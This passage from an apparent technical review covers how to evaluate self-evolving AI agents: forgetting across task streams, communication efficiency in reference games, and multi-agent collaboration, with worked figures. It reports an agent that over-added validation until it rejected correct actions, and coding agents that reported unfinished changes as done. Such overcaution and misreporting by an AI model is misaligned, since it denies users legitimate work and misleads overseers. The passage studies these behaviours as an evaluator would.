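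The ordinary version kept adding validation steps after failures, until it rejected actions that were slightly unusual but correct. The protected version stayed shorter, which may explain why it did better on both kinds of task. But most of its advantage on complex tasks came from retail requests, where the score rose from 20.3 to 45.3 per cent. The protection made no difference on complex airline requests.

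The tests were probably small. The percentages for simple tasks fit test sets of 14, 30 and 24 tasks. If so, the protected agent completed 35 of the 68 tasks and the ordinary agent completed 27. But across two editing models, three services and two levels of difficulty, the protected agent scored higher in nine of the twelve combinations and the same in the other three.

The improvements were smaller for other kinds of learned state. One agent kept a limited library of mathematical skills and learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory. Merging related skills and protecting useful ones from deletion raised its final algebra score from 84.3 to 85.9 per cent with GPT-5 nano. The penalty added 0.1 to 1.4 points for small models that changed their weights while learning three medical subjects. Protecting reliable memories reduced the average gap in retention from 2.3 to 0.7 per cent for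 agents with a memory store. The main tables compare two evolved agents but omit scores from before the new learning, so they don't show what share of the forgetting the remedy prevented.

A simpler precaution is to add instructions without rewriting the old ones. GEPA happened to do this in the domain stream, where its prompt grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters but kept all six sections on science experiments word for word, and the agent forgot nothing about the experiments. However, GEPA doesn't ensure that old instructions stay intact, and in the compound stream it compressed its database advice.

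Mixing the kinds of task did not protect GEPA either. Chen and colleagues ran the four kinds from the compound stream in random order, so the agent kept returning to each. GEPA's terminal advantage fell from 5.8 to 0.9 points, and its scores on both databases ended lower than they started. Meta-Harness did slightly better with mixed tasks, at 1.9 points compared with 0.8, and ReasoningBank did slightly worse. Meta-Harness's update gate had helped it avoid losses in two of the ordered streams, but mainly by rejecting half or more of the proposed changes.

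A more promising approach is to attach a condition to each rule. In a preliminary version of the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Meta-Harness wrote a branch that asked for source code in repair tasks and a test file in test-writing tasks. The branch identified test-writing tasks by a fixed phrase that all their requests shared. When the researchers varied the wording, the evolving harness no longer produced such branches. The finance team could supply the missing information by labelling each request with the department it comes from.

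### From short streams to a working life

The longest stream in these experiments has 200 tasks. A finance assistant handling ten requests a day would reach that number in 20 working days. EvoLink-Bench's streams have at most 32 tasks, EvoPathBench's have five learning episodes, and the coding agents switched task types only once.

A single clear loss in a short stream can disprove the claim that an agent always keeps what it learns, but short streams are poor evidence of how fast it forgets. GEPA's score on one kind of request fell 13.0 points during 50 tasks of another kind, but it couldn't keep falling at that rate for a year. The loss might level off, or the agent might relearn the skill when the earlier kind of request returned. None of Chen and colleagues' ordered streams returns to an earlier kind of task, so only their mixed stream gives any evidence about whether an agent relearns.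 Long use could also cause problems that a short stream can't, such as a store with thousands of similar memories.

Differences in experimental design make it hard to predict even the size of the losses. Meta-Harness lost 62 points on software repairs in one experiment and about 10 points at most in the other, but the two experiments used different base models. Zhao and colleagues also tested the agents on tasks they had practised, which raised their scores before the drop, and a coding harness can reject a whole submission over one wrong file. No experiment varied these factors one at a time. Feedback was also cleaner than agents would get in an office, since most of it came from automatic tests or known market returns.

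*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's time at college, from enrolment through classes, clubs and course selection to final exams. Earlier choices affect later ones, and the agent has to remember appointments and act without being prompted. The best model tested, GPT-5, scored 17.9 out of 100. Cai and colleagues blame poor long-term memory and a lack of initiative, and report that adding memory and prompting the agent to be proactive helped.

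That score dates from August 2025, and newer models may do much better. It also measures how well an agent gets through the simulated course, not how much it improves along the way. A capable model could score well on StuLife from the first week and learn nothing, so only a comparison with a non-evolving baseline would show learning.

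## Measuring whether communication improves

An agent communicates better if it understands requests sooner, asks a question only when it needs the answer, and writes messages that people can use with less effort. An evaluator can count all of these effects without judging the agent's prose.

| Effect | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands requests sooner | Corrections per session | Users may write clearer requests or stop correcting mistakes |
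| It asks when it must, and only then | Missed questions per incomplete request, and needless questions per complete request | A single count of questions hides which kind has changed |
| People understand it with less effort | Words or turns per success, at equal success | A short message may leave out something important |
| People can act on what it writes | Share of messages after which the reader does the right thing | The usual reader may already know what the message omits |

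Evaluations should measure separately how often an agent fails to ask a necessary clarifying question and how often it asks a needless one. Suppose the finance team sends its assistant 40 requests with a detail missing and 60 complete ones. At first, the assistant asks for clarification on 20 of the incomplete requests and 6 of the complete ones. After a hundred sessions, it asks on 30 of the incomplete requests and 24 of the complete ones. It now misses a quarter of the questions it should ask, down from half, but it asks needless questions on 40 per cent of complete requests, up from 10 per cent.

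Whether this is an improvement depends on how much time each error wastes. If a missed question leads to 30 minutes of rework and a needless one takes two minutes to answer, the total time lost falls from 612 minutes to 348. If users can instead spot and fix a wrong table in one minute, the total rises from 32 minutes to 58. The evaluator can create requests known to be incomplete by taking complete ones and deleting a detail that the assistant cannot look up.

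### How people form shared names

Effort is hard to compare in office work because two messages seldom serve exactly the same purpose. Psychologists avoid this problem with repeated reference games, in which two partners describe the same objects again and again. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied pairs of people arranging tangrams, figures made from simple geometric shapes. One partner described the figures so that the other could put a matching set in the same order. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that the partners share the work of finding a description. The speaker offers a phrase, and the two repair, expand or replace it until both accept it, while trying to keep their joint effort low.

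Partners can come to need far fewer words and turns as they repeat a task. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a pair who needed 54 words and six turns to refer to a figure in the first round, 11 words and two turns by the third, and four words and two turns by the sixth.

Psychologists call such a name a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to refer to something. In the finance team, "the regional sales table after refunds, in the format the board likes" might become "the board table". Partners then come to expect the established name. According to *Private Etymology* (2026), a paper on shared symbols between people and AI systems, listeners may have difficulty when a partner unexpectedly changes it.

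### Language models in the same games

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models that can process images, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each game used four similar images, and each image was the target six times, making 24 trials. GPT-4 played the listener. Hua and Artzi measured success, message length and how often the speaker introduced new words for an image. Replacing "dancer" with "skater" raises this last measure, but only dropping words from a description does not.

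None of the models became more efficient without special instructions. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while the other two mostly repeated their first ones. When told to shorten their messages, these three stronger models did so, but they kept changing their wording, which makes messages harder for a listener to interpret. They settled on short, stable names only when also told to reuse words from earlier messages.

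Those models are now old, and later results with GPT-5 are more mixed. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents, and mixed pairs. Partners took turns describing ten tangrams over 50 rounds, five rounds for each figure. Pairs of people raised their success rate from 81 to 93 per cent and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of agents improved from 56 to 99 per cent but shortened their descriptions only from 58 words to 56. The mixed pairs, which most resemble the finance team and its assistant, improved only from 54 to 70 per cent, with messages of about 30 words.

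In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use brief analogies and to shorten its descriptions over the game. Messages in mixed pairs became about as short as those between people, but the pairs were still less successful and reused fewer words, so excessive length was only part of the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models may interpret the figures differently. In the first experiment, 68 per cent of descriptions between people were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5 per cent between agents, which relied much more on lists of shapes.

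*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra et al., 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people. The people went from about five turns per correct guess to about two, and late in the session they used only about 30 per cent as many descriptive words as at the start. The agents needed about two turns throughout, still used about 90 per cent as many descriptive words late in the session, and failed more often in later rounds.

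The agents needed fewer turns per success than people did (an average of 2.03 against 2.56), but they used more words per round (about 129 against about 21). A report on effort should include both turns and words, because an agent can use fewer turns by putting everything into one long message.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether partners used the same words because they had worked together. They made artificial pairs by combining rounds from two real pairs that had described the same figure at a similar stage, so both partners knew the figure but had not worked with each other. Among people, about one turn in five contained a shared expression in the real pairs, but such turns were rare in the artificial pairs. Among agents, about 98 per cent of turns contained a shared expression in both the real and artificial pairs. The agents' common vocabulary came from the model's usual way of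 describing shapes, and their long messages made shared expressions more likely.

Jones and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about pairs of agents. They argue that their agents built conventions during the game, because the success rate started low and rose quickly. Wang and colleagues' agents had less to learn, since they succeeded in 96 per cent of early rounds. They also had fewer chances to shorten a name, because a session ended whenever an agent revealed the target's label. As a result, the average pair of agents referred to each figure only 1.72 times, compared with 3.93 for people. But Jones and colleagues didn't test their agents with new partners. Their agents may have learned how to describe the figures to any copy of GPT-5.

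Other experiments found less improvement when models communicated with each other. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Jones et al., 2026) reports that pairs of models became less successful over four rounds of a task in which partners with fixed roles described pictures of baskets. *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds, while pairs of models formed no comparable conventions.

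### Training models to be brief

Talking takes effort, so people have a reason to shorten their messages. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a similar incentive. In simulated games, the speaker produced four descriptions of each target. The training favoured the shortest description that the listener understood over longer ones and ones that led to a wrong guess.

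The trained model then played with people. Over a game, its descriptions of photographs became 41 per cent shorter while success rose by about 15 per cent. Its descriptions of tangrams became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the last repetition, listeners responded faster to this model than to one trained only for success.

The model had to be trained for both success and brevity to produce short messages that a listener could still understand. Training for success alone produced messages that grew 7 per cent longer during the game, and training for brevity alone reduced a simulated listener's success almost to chance. However, the model trained only for success had a higher success rate than the one trained for both, so a finance team might prefer it despite the longer messages if a misunderstanding could send a payment to the wrong supplier.

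In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two small models on examples from television scripts, where characters often use a shorter name after the first mention. They then tested the models on a game that used names of everyday items instead of images. Over six repetitions, Gemma's descriptions shrank from 42.1 to 31.0 characters and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6. Human participants reached 17.3 characters, but this figure excludes the 35.5 per cent who kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these participants misunderstood the instructions. The human figure is therefore a target for a model that should form conventions, but a poor estimate of how the average participant behaved.

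### The new-reader test

A name that saves two partners time can confuse everyone else. Suppose the finance assistant writes a monthly summary for an accountant. Over a hundred sessions, the summary shrinks from 400 words to 240, and the accountant still acts on it correctly 9 times in 10. New readers act correctly on 9 in 10 of the early summaries but only 6 in 10 of the late ones.

Words per success would not show this. For the accountant, it falls from 400 / 0.9 = 444 to 240 / 0.9 = 267. For new readers, it also falls, from 444 to 240 / 0.6 = 400, even though four in ten late summaries lead to a mistake. Words per success is a fair measure of effort only when the success rates are equal.

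The evaluator also needs enough summaries. With ten early and ten late summaries, chance alone gives the difference between success rates of 90 and 60 per cent a standard deviation of about 18 points. With a hundred of each, this falls to about 6 points.

Hua and Artzi's experiments include a real but much smaller case of the same effect. They showed models the descriptions that people had written for their partners, without the earlier conversation. GPT-4 chose the right image for 87.5 per cent of descriptions from the first repetition and 83.8 per cent from the last. Gemini, Claude and LLaVa had smaller declines. When GPT-4 could read the whole conversation and the images kept the same labels, it eventually reached 100 per cent. The fixed labels may have helped, because GPT-4 could match a phrase to a label without looking at the image.

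New readers should know the work but not the history. A newly hired accountant would be suitable, but someone who has never read a sales table might fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant's writing. Each reader should see only a few messages, because readers pick up the assistant's shorthand as they read.

The assistant wrote the summary for somebody who knew the shorthand, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that it has become a worse writer. Pacts between people have the same limitation. Research cited in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) found that a name agreed with one partner could slow or confuse another. The evaluator should therefore run the test again, telling the assistant beforehand that the reader is new. If success returns to 9 in 10, the assistant can still write for newcomers. If it stays at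 6 in 10, the shorthand has spread to messages where it does harm.

### Scores from judges and users

Having a language model grade messages is cheaper than having people act on them. MultiAgentBench, which Wu and colleagues used to test teams with memory, evaluates both communication between agents and task completion. A model's grade reflects how a message reads. To show that these grades measure communication, an evaluator would have to check that higher-graded messages lead to fewer mistakes by the agents or people who receive them.

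LLM judges are easier to check when they answer a narrow question. Hua and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two replies used a more concise name for something already mentioned, and compared its judgments with those of human annotators. The trained version of Gemma won 121 comparisons with the original, lost 45 and tied 299. This is good evidence that the trained version used shorter names, but nobody had to act on the replies, so it doesn't show that the replies were easier to understand.

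How an evaluator adds up the judgments can also inflate a model's score. Hua and colleagues calculated a "competence rate" against human writers that counts ties as successes. The original Gemma scored 71.9 per cent, although it won 88 comparisons and lost 130. It won 40 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

Broader questions about quality leave more room for bias. Vaduguru and colleagues note that training on human feedback tends to make models' responses longer. A judge that has learned a similar preference may grade the 400-word summary above the 240-word one regardless of what the reader needs. It may also favour agreeable messages, such as a report that opens with praise for the manager's forecast before stating that sales missed it.

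An evaluator can test for both biases by giving the judge two messages with the same facts, one of which has added padding or compliments. If that message gets a higher grade, the judge is rewarding the additions rather than useful information. A preference for short messages could instead reward omissions. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that an efficient model could persuade someone to choose a product quickly by withholding important information about it.

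Users' ratings can also be misleading. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, people rated GPT-5 as more helpful, more adaptable, better at taking their perspective and better at using shared history when it had instructions to behave like a person. Its success rate rose slightly, but its reuse of words from earlier descriptions, a more direct sign of shared history, did not rise significantly.

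Nie and colleagues infer Synergy's rewards for intent and expression from users' next messages, so they don't need to ask for ratings. But a user who has given up can look much like one who is satisfied. Suppose the finance assistant misunderstands 20 of every 100 requests. At first, users correct 15 of these mistakes, but later they correct only 5 because it is quicker to fix the tables themselves. Corrections fall by two-thirds, although the assistant understands requests no better. The evaluator could find the uncorrected mistakes by checking a random sample of sessions without complaints.

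### Users who adapt to the agent

People change how they communicate too. Jones and colleagues found that people wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. If the accountant has to add 200 words to each request to get a summary 160 words shorter, the accountant and the agent together write 40 more words than before. The evaluator should therefore count words on both sides, in keeping with Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's idea of joint effort.

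Users may also learn which phrases the assistant misreads and avoid them. An evaluator can separate the users' learning from the assistant's by testing new and experienced users with both a new and an evolved assistant. The table gives invented results, in corrections per ten requests.

| | New assistant | Evolved assistant |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 6 | 5 |
| Experienced users | 3 | 2 |

Comparing the first session with the last would show a fall from 6 corrections to 2. The users' experience accounts for 3 of the 4 corrections avoided, and the assistant's learning for only 1, so a new team member would still have to make 5. The evaluator should assign users to the two assistants at random, because otherwise the more patient users might end up with the same assistant.

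### From one conversation to a hundred sessions

There is very little evidence on how an agent's communication changes over its lifetime. Each reference game took place within a single conversation, and the model could see the earlier rounds. Jones and colleagues' games had 50 rounds and Hua and Artzi's had 24, and neither experiment tested whether an agent could use a shared name in a later conversation. The training methods make lasting changes, but developers apply them before the agent meets its users.

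The tests on task streams followed the habit of asking for missing details, but not whether the agent's messages became easier to understand.

A longer test could repeat a reference game over the assistant's working life. The accountant and the assistant would discuss the same ten reports in sessions 1, 25, 50 and 100, in a new conversation each time. The assistant could then use a shared name without a reminder only if its learned state had preserved it. The accountant would also remember the names, so the evaluator would need to compare the assistant with a non-evolving baseline and run a state-off test. New readers would receive copies of the messages at each checkpoint. After session 50, the accountant could rename one report to test whether the assistant adopts the new name and still understands colleagues who use the old one.

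## Measuring whether collaboration improves

Two agents can exchange clear messages and still achieve less together than one of them would alone. To find out whether an agent has become a better collaborator, an evaluator has to compare teams with their members. Collaboration gain is what a team achieves beyond its members working alone:

collaboration gain = team's score − best member's score alone

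Suppose the finance assistant prepares month-end reports with a second agent that specialises in invoices. Together they complete 70 per cent of the reports, using 90,000 tokens per attempt. The assistant alone completes 60 per cent, using 30,000 tokens per attempt, and the invoice agent alone does worse. The collaboration gain is therefore 10 percentage points, but each attempt uses 60,000 more tokens. Per completed report, the pair uses about 129,000 tokens (90,000 / 0.7) and the assistant alone uses 50,000 (30,000 / 0.6).

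The gain from collaboration can shrink as the agents improve. If the assistant alone completes 75 per cent of tasks after a hundred sessions and the pair completes 80 per cent, the gain has halved from 10 points to 5, although both scores have risen. The evaluator should therefore report the pair's score, the solo score and the tokens used at every checkpoint.

### When a team helps

Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends largely on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and the same limit on total steps. On financial analysis, single agents averaged 0.349 and teams with a coordinator averaged 0.631, because team members could research different sources at the same time. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the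 one before, single agents averaged 0.568 and coordinated teams averaged 0.282. In one case, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps, while a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, leaving only the third with useful work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. An assistant that learns to do a job well may therefore be right to stop sharing it with other agents. Its collaboration gain on that job would then fall to zero, even though its judgment about when to collaborate had improved.

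The measured benefit of collaboration also depends on the baseline. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills gather materials, trade and fight. Teams running Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0 per cent of the tasks. A single agent with every role and item completed 28.6 per cent, and a team that couldn't send messages completed 22.9 per cent.

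The 23.4-point difference between the team and the single agent probably overstates the value of collaboration. Each agent acts once per round, so a team of three can take three times as many actions as a single agent in the same number of rounds. The 29.1-point difference between the team with and without messages is better evidence that communication helped, because the number of agents stays the same. The baseline percentages are consistent with a set of 35 tasks, so the baselines may not have been run on all 100, but the ordinary team scored a similar 54.3 per cent on a subset of that size.

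### Strong agents that work badly together

An agent's solo score is a poor guide to how well it will collaborate. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on small mazes under three conditions:

1. One agent sees the whole map.
2. One agent sees two copies of the map, each with about half of the squares hidden, and has to combine them.
3. Two copies of the same model get one incomplete map each and must agree on every move.

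Almost all the models did worse in pairs than alone. Some also had trouble combining two maps by themselves, but the second condition lets an evaluator separate that problem from difficulty working with a partner. In one failed attempt, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row.

The partner and the order of speaking also mattered. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair covered on average 77 per cent of the distance to the goal if o3 spoke first and 62 per cent if GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 would set out a coordinate system and ask for the missing squares when it spoke first, but tended to copy its partner's looser style when it spoke second. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models.

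Coding agents had similar trouble. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program, each in its own copy of the code. The pair succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

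Messages reduced conflicting edits but made no significant difference to success. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. Similarly, two finance agents could divide a report into sections and then use different definitions of revenue.

In a smaller test, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, some decline was inevitable. A 68.6 per cent success rate on two features implies about 83 per cent on each, which would give 57 per cent for three features and 47 per cent for four. The actual rates were lower, so the extra coordination probably did some harm.

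Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may collaborate better. Neither experiment followed agents through a stream of tasks, so the results show how well the models worked together at one time but not whether they would collaborate better with experience.

### Delegation, duplicated work and recovery

If the collaboration gain changes, the evaluator needs to know which part of the teamwork changed. Delegation is easiest to test with jobs whose best partner the evaluator already knows. Suppose the invoice agent completes 90 per cent of invoice checks and a payroll agent completes 60 per cent. If the finance assistant sends 70 of 100 checks to the invoice agent and the rest to the payroll agent, it can expect 81 successes, 9 fewer than if it sent them all to the invoice agent. If it sends 95 to the invoice agent after a hundred sessions, the shortfall is 1.5. The test should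 include jobs that the assistant ought to keep for itself, because otherwise an agent that delegates everything could get a perfect score. The evaluator could also swap the two partners' skills partway through, to see whether the assistant adjusts its delegation.

Duplicated work is harder to count, because some repetition is a sensible check. Shu and colleagues use a broader measure called causal collaboration effectiveness. A language model works backwards from the action that completed the task and marks every earlier action that helped make it possible. The score, listed as "useful actions" in the table, is the share of all actions that the model marks. A failed task scores zero.

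| Model | Messages per task | Tasks completed (%) | Useful actions, all tasks (%) | Useful actions, completed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.0 | 52 | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.6 | 45 | 29.4 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 44.1 | 36 | 20.6 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 7.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that fewer than a third of actions contributed to success, even for the best model. Most of that apparent waste comes from the rule that failed tasks score zero. In completed tasks, around 60 per cent of actions were useful for every model (62.5 per cent for DeepSeek, calculated by dividing its overall share by its success rate). An agent that completes more tasks will therefore seem to waste less effort, even if its teamwork is no more efficient. A test over time should separately report the share of useful actions in completed tasks.

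The table also shows that the number of messages is not a reliable sign of good teamwork. GPT-5 Mini sent the most but ranked third of the four models in success. DeepSeek sent the fewest and came last, and Gemini did far worse without any messages. The content was often the problem. In a sample of 61 faulty messages from Gemini's teams, 23 were out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks to make a staff that the team had already made.

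An evaluator can test recovery from a partner's error by planting mistakes. Suppose the invoice agent hands over 100 totals, 20 of which contain a wrong digit. The evaluator would count how many wrong totals the finance assistant catches and how many correct ones it rejects, since an assistant that rechecks everything would catch every error but save no work. Agents also need a way to check what their partners report. In *CooperBench*, agents sometimes reported a change as finished when it was missing, and their partners couldn't see the reporting agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant code into the message.

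Some published figures on how errors spread are easy to mistake for failure rates. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that teams without cross-checking amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Teams typically failed tasks at only 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

An assistant that recovers from an error once may not have learned to prevent it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, found that these systems rarely use a diagnosed failure to change how the team works. An evaluator could therefore plant the same kind of error again in later sessions to see whether the assistant has started asking for invoice totals in a form it can verify.

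### Remembering who knows what

People in a good team don't all need to know the same things, as long as they know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory in 1987. According to *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), a paper on teams of people and AI, members learn who has which expertise, keep track of it, and go to the right person when they need it. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to share knowledge within organisations, argues that people stop updating their knowledge of who knows what as their workload grows, so transactive memory rarely works beyond small, stable teams.

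An agent could update its directory automatically after every task. Wu and colleagues built this into LLMA-Mem, which gives a team of agents three kinds of memory:

- **Episodic memory** records each task, including who took part, what they did, how it turned out and the lessons that a language model drew from it.
- **Procedural memory** holds strategies that worked more than once. After every few tasks, the system groups episodes with similar lessons and writes a procedure for any group that contains at least two successes.
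- **Transactive memory** holds a profile of each agent, with its specialisms, its success rate and its history with each partner. It also records which combinations of agents suit which tasks.

When a task arrives, the system looks for a relevant procedure and falls back on individual episodes if it finds none. It ranks procedures by their similarity to the task plus their past success rate. It uses the transactive memory when it divides the work and assigns roles.

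Under one procedure from the coding tasks, the first agent had to write a working draft before anyone started planning, so that the others had something to build on. The procedure had 24 successes and 22 failures, a success rate of 52 per cent. These counts don't measure how often the team would have succeeded without the procedure, so they aren't enough to judge whether that rate is good.

The profiles have a similar problem. An agent's success rate is its successes divided by its tasks. If success means that the whole team succeeded, agents that always work together will have the same rate, no matter which of them did the work. Faulty formulas from the finance assistant would lower the invoice agent's success rate as much as the finance assistant's.

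LLMA-Mem can store memories in three ways. With local storage, each agent keeps its own. With shared storage, all agents use one common store. The hybrid version keeps episodes private but shares procedures and statistics about the team.

### Mixed results for coordination

Wu and colleagues tested LLMA-Mem on 100 tasks in each of three environments, with each team running one of four models. Each task received one score for its result and another, the coordination score, for the agents' communication and planning. The table shows how many points LLMA-Mem added to each team's coordination score, compared with the same team without memory.

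| Model | Coding | Research | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.46 | −4.86 | +0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.90 | +7.17 | −1.33 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | −0.34 | −1.90 | −3.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.46 | +0.45 | +10.11 |

Coordination improved in seven of the twelve comparisons and got worse in five. The average change was +1.1 points, but without the two largest gains it would be −0.4. Task scores improved more consistently, rising in nine comparisons, falling in two and staying the same in one. The results therefore give some evidence that memory helped teams complete tasks, but little evidence that it improved their coordination.

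The combined score makes the results look more consistent than they are. Wu and colleagues averaged the task and coordination scores, then summarised each stream with AAS, which gives early tasks far more weight than late ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on research, the task score rose by 2.50 points and the coordination score fell by 4.86, so their average fell by 1.18, but AAS rose by 0.83.

The opposite happened with Qwen3-next-80B on research. Its task score rose by 10.67 points and its coordination score fell by 1.90, so the average rose by about 4.4, but AAS fell by 0.59. Wu and colleagues attribute this fall to worse coordination, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the task score rose more than five times as much as the coordination score fell. The timing of the gains and losses could explain both cases.

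Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded all the teams, including its own. Any preference for its own style would partly cancel out in a comparison of Claude's teams with and without memory, but it could distort a comparison between Claude's teams and Qwen's.

The reported token savings need correcting too. Wu and colleagues give reductions of up to 171.7 per cent compared with two other memory systems, but a reduction can't exceed 100 per cent. They may have divided the difference by LLMA-Mem's own token use. If so, the other system used 2.717 times as many tokens as LLMA-Mem, and the saving was 1.717 / 2.717 = 63 per cent. That would still be a large saving, but it doesn't show how LLMA-Mem's token use compares with that of a team without memory.

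Local storage had the best AAS in a further test with Qwen3-32B on coding, at 49.43 compared with 48.62 for shared storage and 46.92 for the hybrid. Wu and colleagues suggest that lessons from one role can mislead an agent in another. For example, an agent that checks code may retrieve a lesson meant for the one that writes it. Similarly, the finance assistant might not benefit from the invoice agent's notes on reading scanned receipts.

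The evidence for local storage is limited because the comparison covers one model in one environment. Wu and colleagues also tried writing procedures after every 2, 10 or 20 tasks instead of every 5. Of the six versions in these two tests, four had a lower AAS than the team without memory (48.01). The main results use the best version, so they probably overstate slightly what a team would gain if it chose its settings in advance. Wu and colleagues never tested LLMA-Mem with only the transactive memory removed, so they did not measure whether knowing who knows what helps.

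### Team size against experience

A team can improve by adding members or by gaining experience. To compare the two, Wu and colleagues ran teams of 1, 3, 5 and 7 agents, all using LLMA-Mem, on 16 research tasks. The table shows the teams' task scores and the ratio of tokens used by seven agents to those used by one.

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Tokens, 7 agents against 1 |
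|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.08 | 76.89 | 77.33 | 78.22 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.08 | 72.44 | 73.75 | 73.33 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 60.95 | 57.95 | 63.33 | 75.71 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.31 | 72.86 | 70.00 | 71.67 | 5.0 times |

For three of the four models, a team of seven agents scored within 1.3 points of a single agent but used at least five times as many tokens. Only Qwen3-next-80B gained much from a larger team.

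The combined score, AAS, again differs from the task score. With Qwen3-32B, AAS rose from 53.22 for one agent to 59.21 for three, although the task score rose by only 0.55. Most of the difference came from the coordination score, which rose from 47.44 to 54.64. But a single agent has nobody to coordinate with, so it isn't clear what its score of 47.44 measures. An evaluator should compare single agents with teams on task scores alone.

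Wu and colleagues conclude that a smaller team can beat a larger one if its memory makes better use of experience. Some smaller teams did score higher. With Qwen3-32B, for example, three agents had an AAS 0.76 points higher than five agents did, but a difference that small over 16 tasks could easily be chance. The test also included no teams without memory, so we can't tell whether experience helped the smaller team more. Scores rose as the teams worked through the tasks, but the later tasks may have been easier.

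A better test would compare fresh and experienced teams of each size. Suppose a fresh team of three scores 50 and an experienced one scores 62, while a fresh team of seven scores 58 and an experienced one scores 63. Experience adds 12 points to the small team's score and 5 to the large team's. The finance team could then use three experienced agents instead of seven and get nearly the same result, probably with less than half the tokens.

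### The partner-swap test

An agent that works with the same partner for a hundred sessions may become better at collaborating in general, or only better at working with that partner. An evaluator can distinguish the two by testing the agent with a new partner.

Suppose a new finance assistant scores 50 on joint reports, whether it works with the usual invoice agent or an unfamiliar one. After a hundred sessions, it scores 62 with the usual agent and 55 with the unfamiliar one.

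total gain with the usual partner = 62 − 50 = 12 points

portable gain = 55 − 50 = 5 points

gain from the relationship = 12 − 5 = 7 points

The portable gain might come from writing clearer handovers or checking totals before using them. The other 7 points might come from shared names for reports, or from knowing that this invoice agent is reliable with supplier bills but makes mistakes with currencies. Those 7 points are useful as long as the partnership lasts, but the finance team could lose them if it replaced the invoice agent.

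The fresh assistant has to work with both partners because some pairs work better together from the start. Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well with another Gemini model, but did no better with the stronger GPT-4.1 than with a copy of itself. If the fresh assistant had scored only 45 with the stranger, the portable gain would be 10 points and the relationship would account for 2. The evaluator should also use several strangers and vary who speaks first, because the order mattered a lot in the mazes.

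The invoice agent, the assistant's usual partner, may have learned as well. To find out, the evaluator could restore the invoice agent to its state before session 1 and pair it with the evolved assistant. If they score 58, then 4 of the 7 points depend on what the invoice agent learned, and the other 3 on what the assistant learned about its partner.

Estimating these differences precisely takes a lot of data. If each score is the percentage of 100 reports that were completed, the 7-point estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 points, because it combines chance variation from four scores. With 1,000 reports per score, the standard deviation falls to about 3 points.

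Agents can also share experience without forming a relationship. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) lets agents save records of their work in a common store for others to retrieve. This improved results on household and web tasks without any coordination between the agents. Despite its name, the method passes on knowledge about tasks rather than about other agents. A partner-swap test would count any benefit that remains after the partner changes as portable. Wu and colleagues didn't test LLMA-Mem with unfamiliar partners, so it isn't known how much of its benefit is portable and how much depends on familiar partners.

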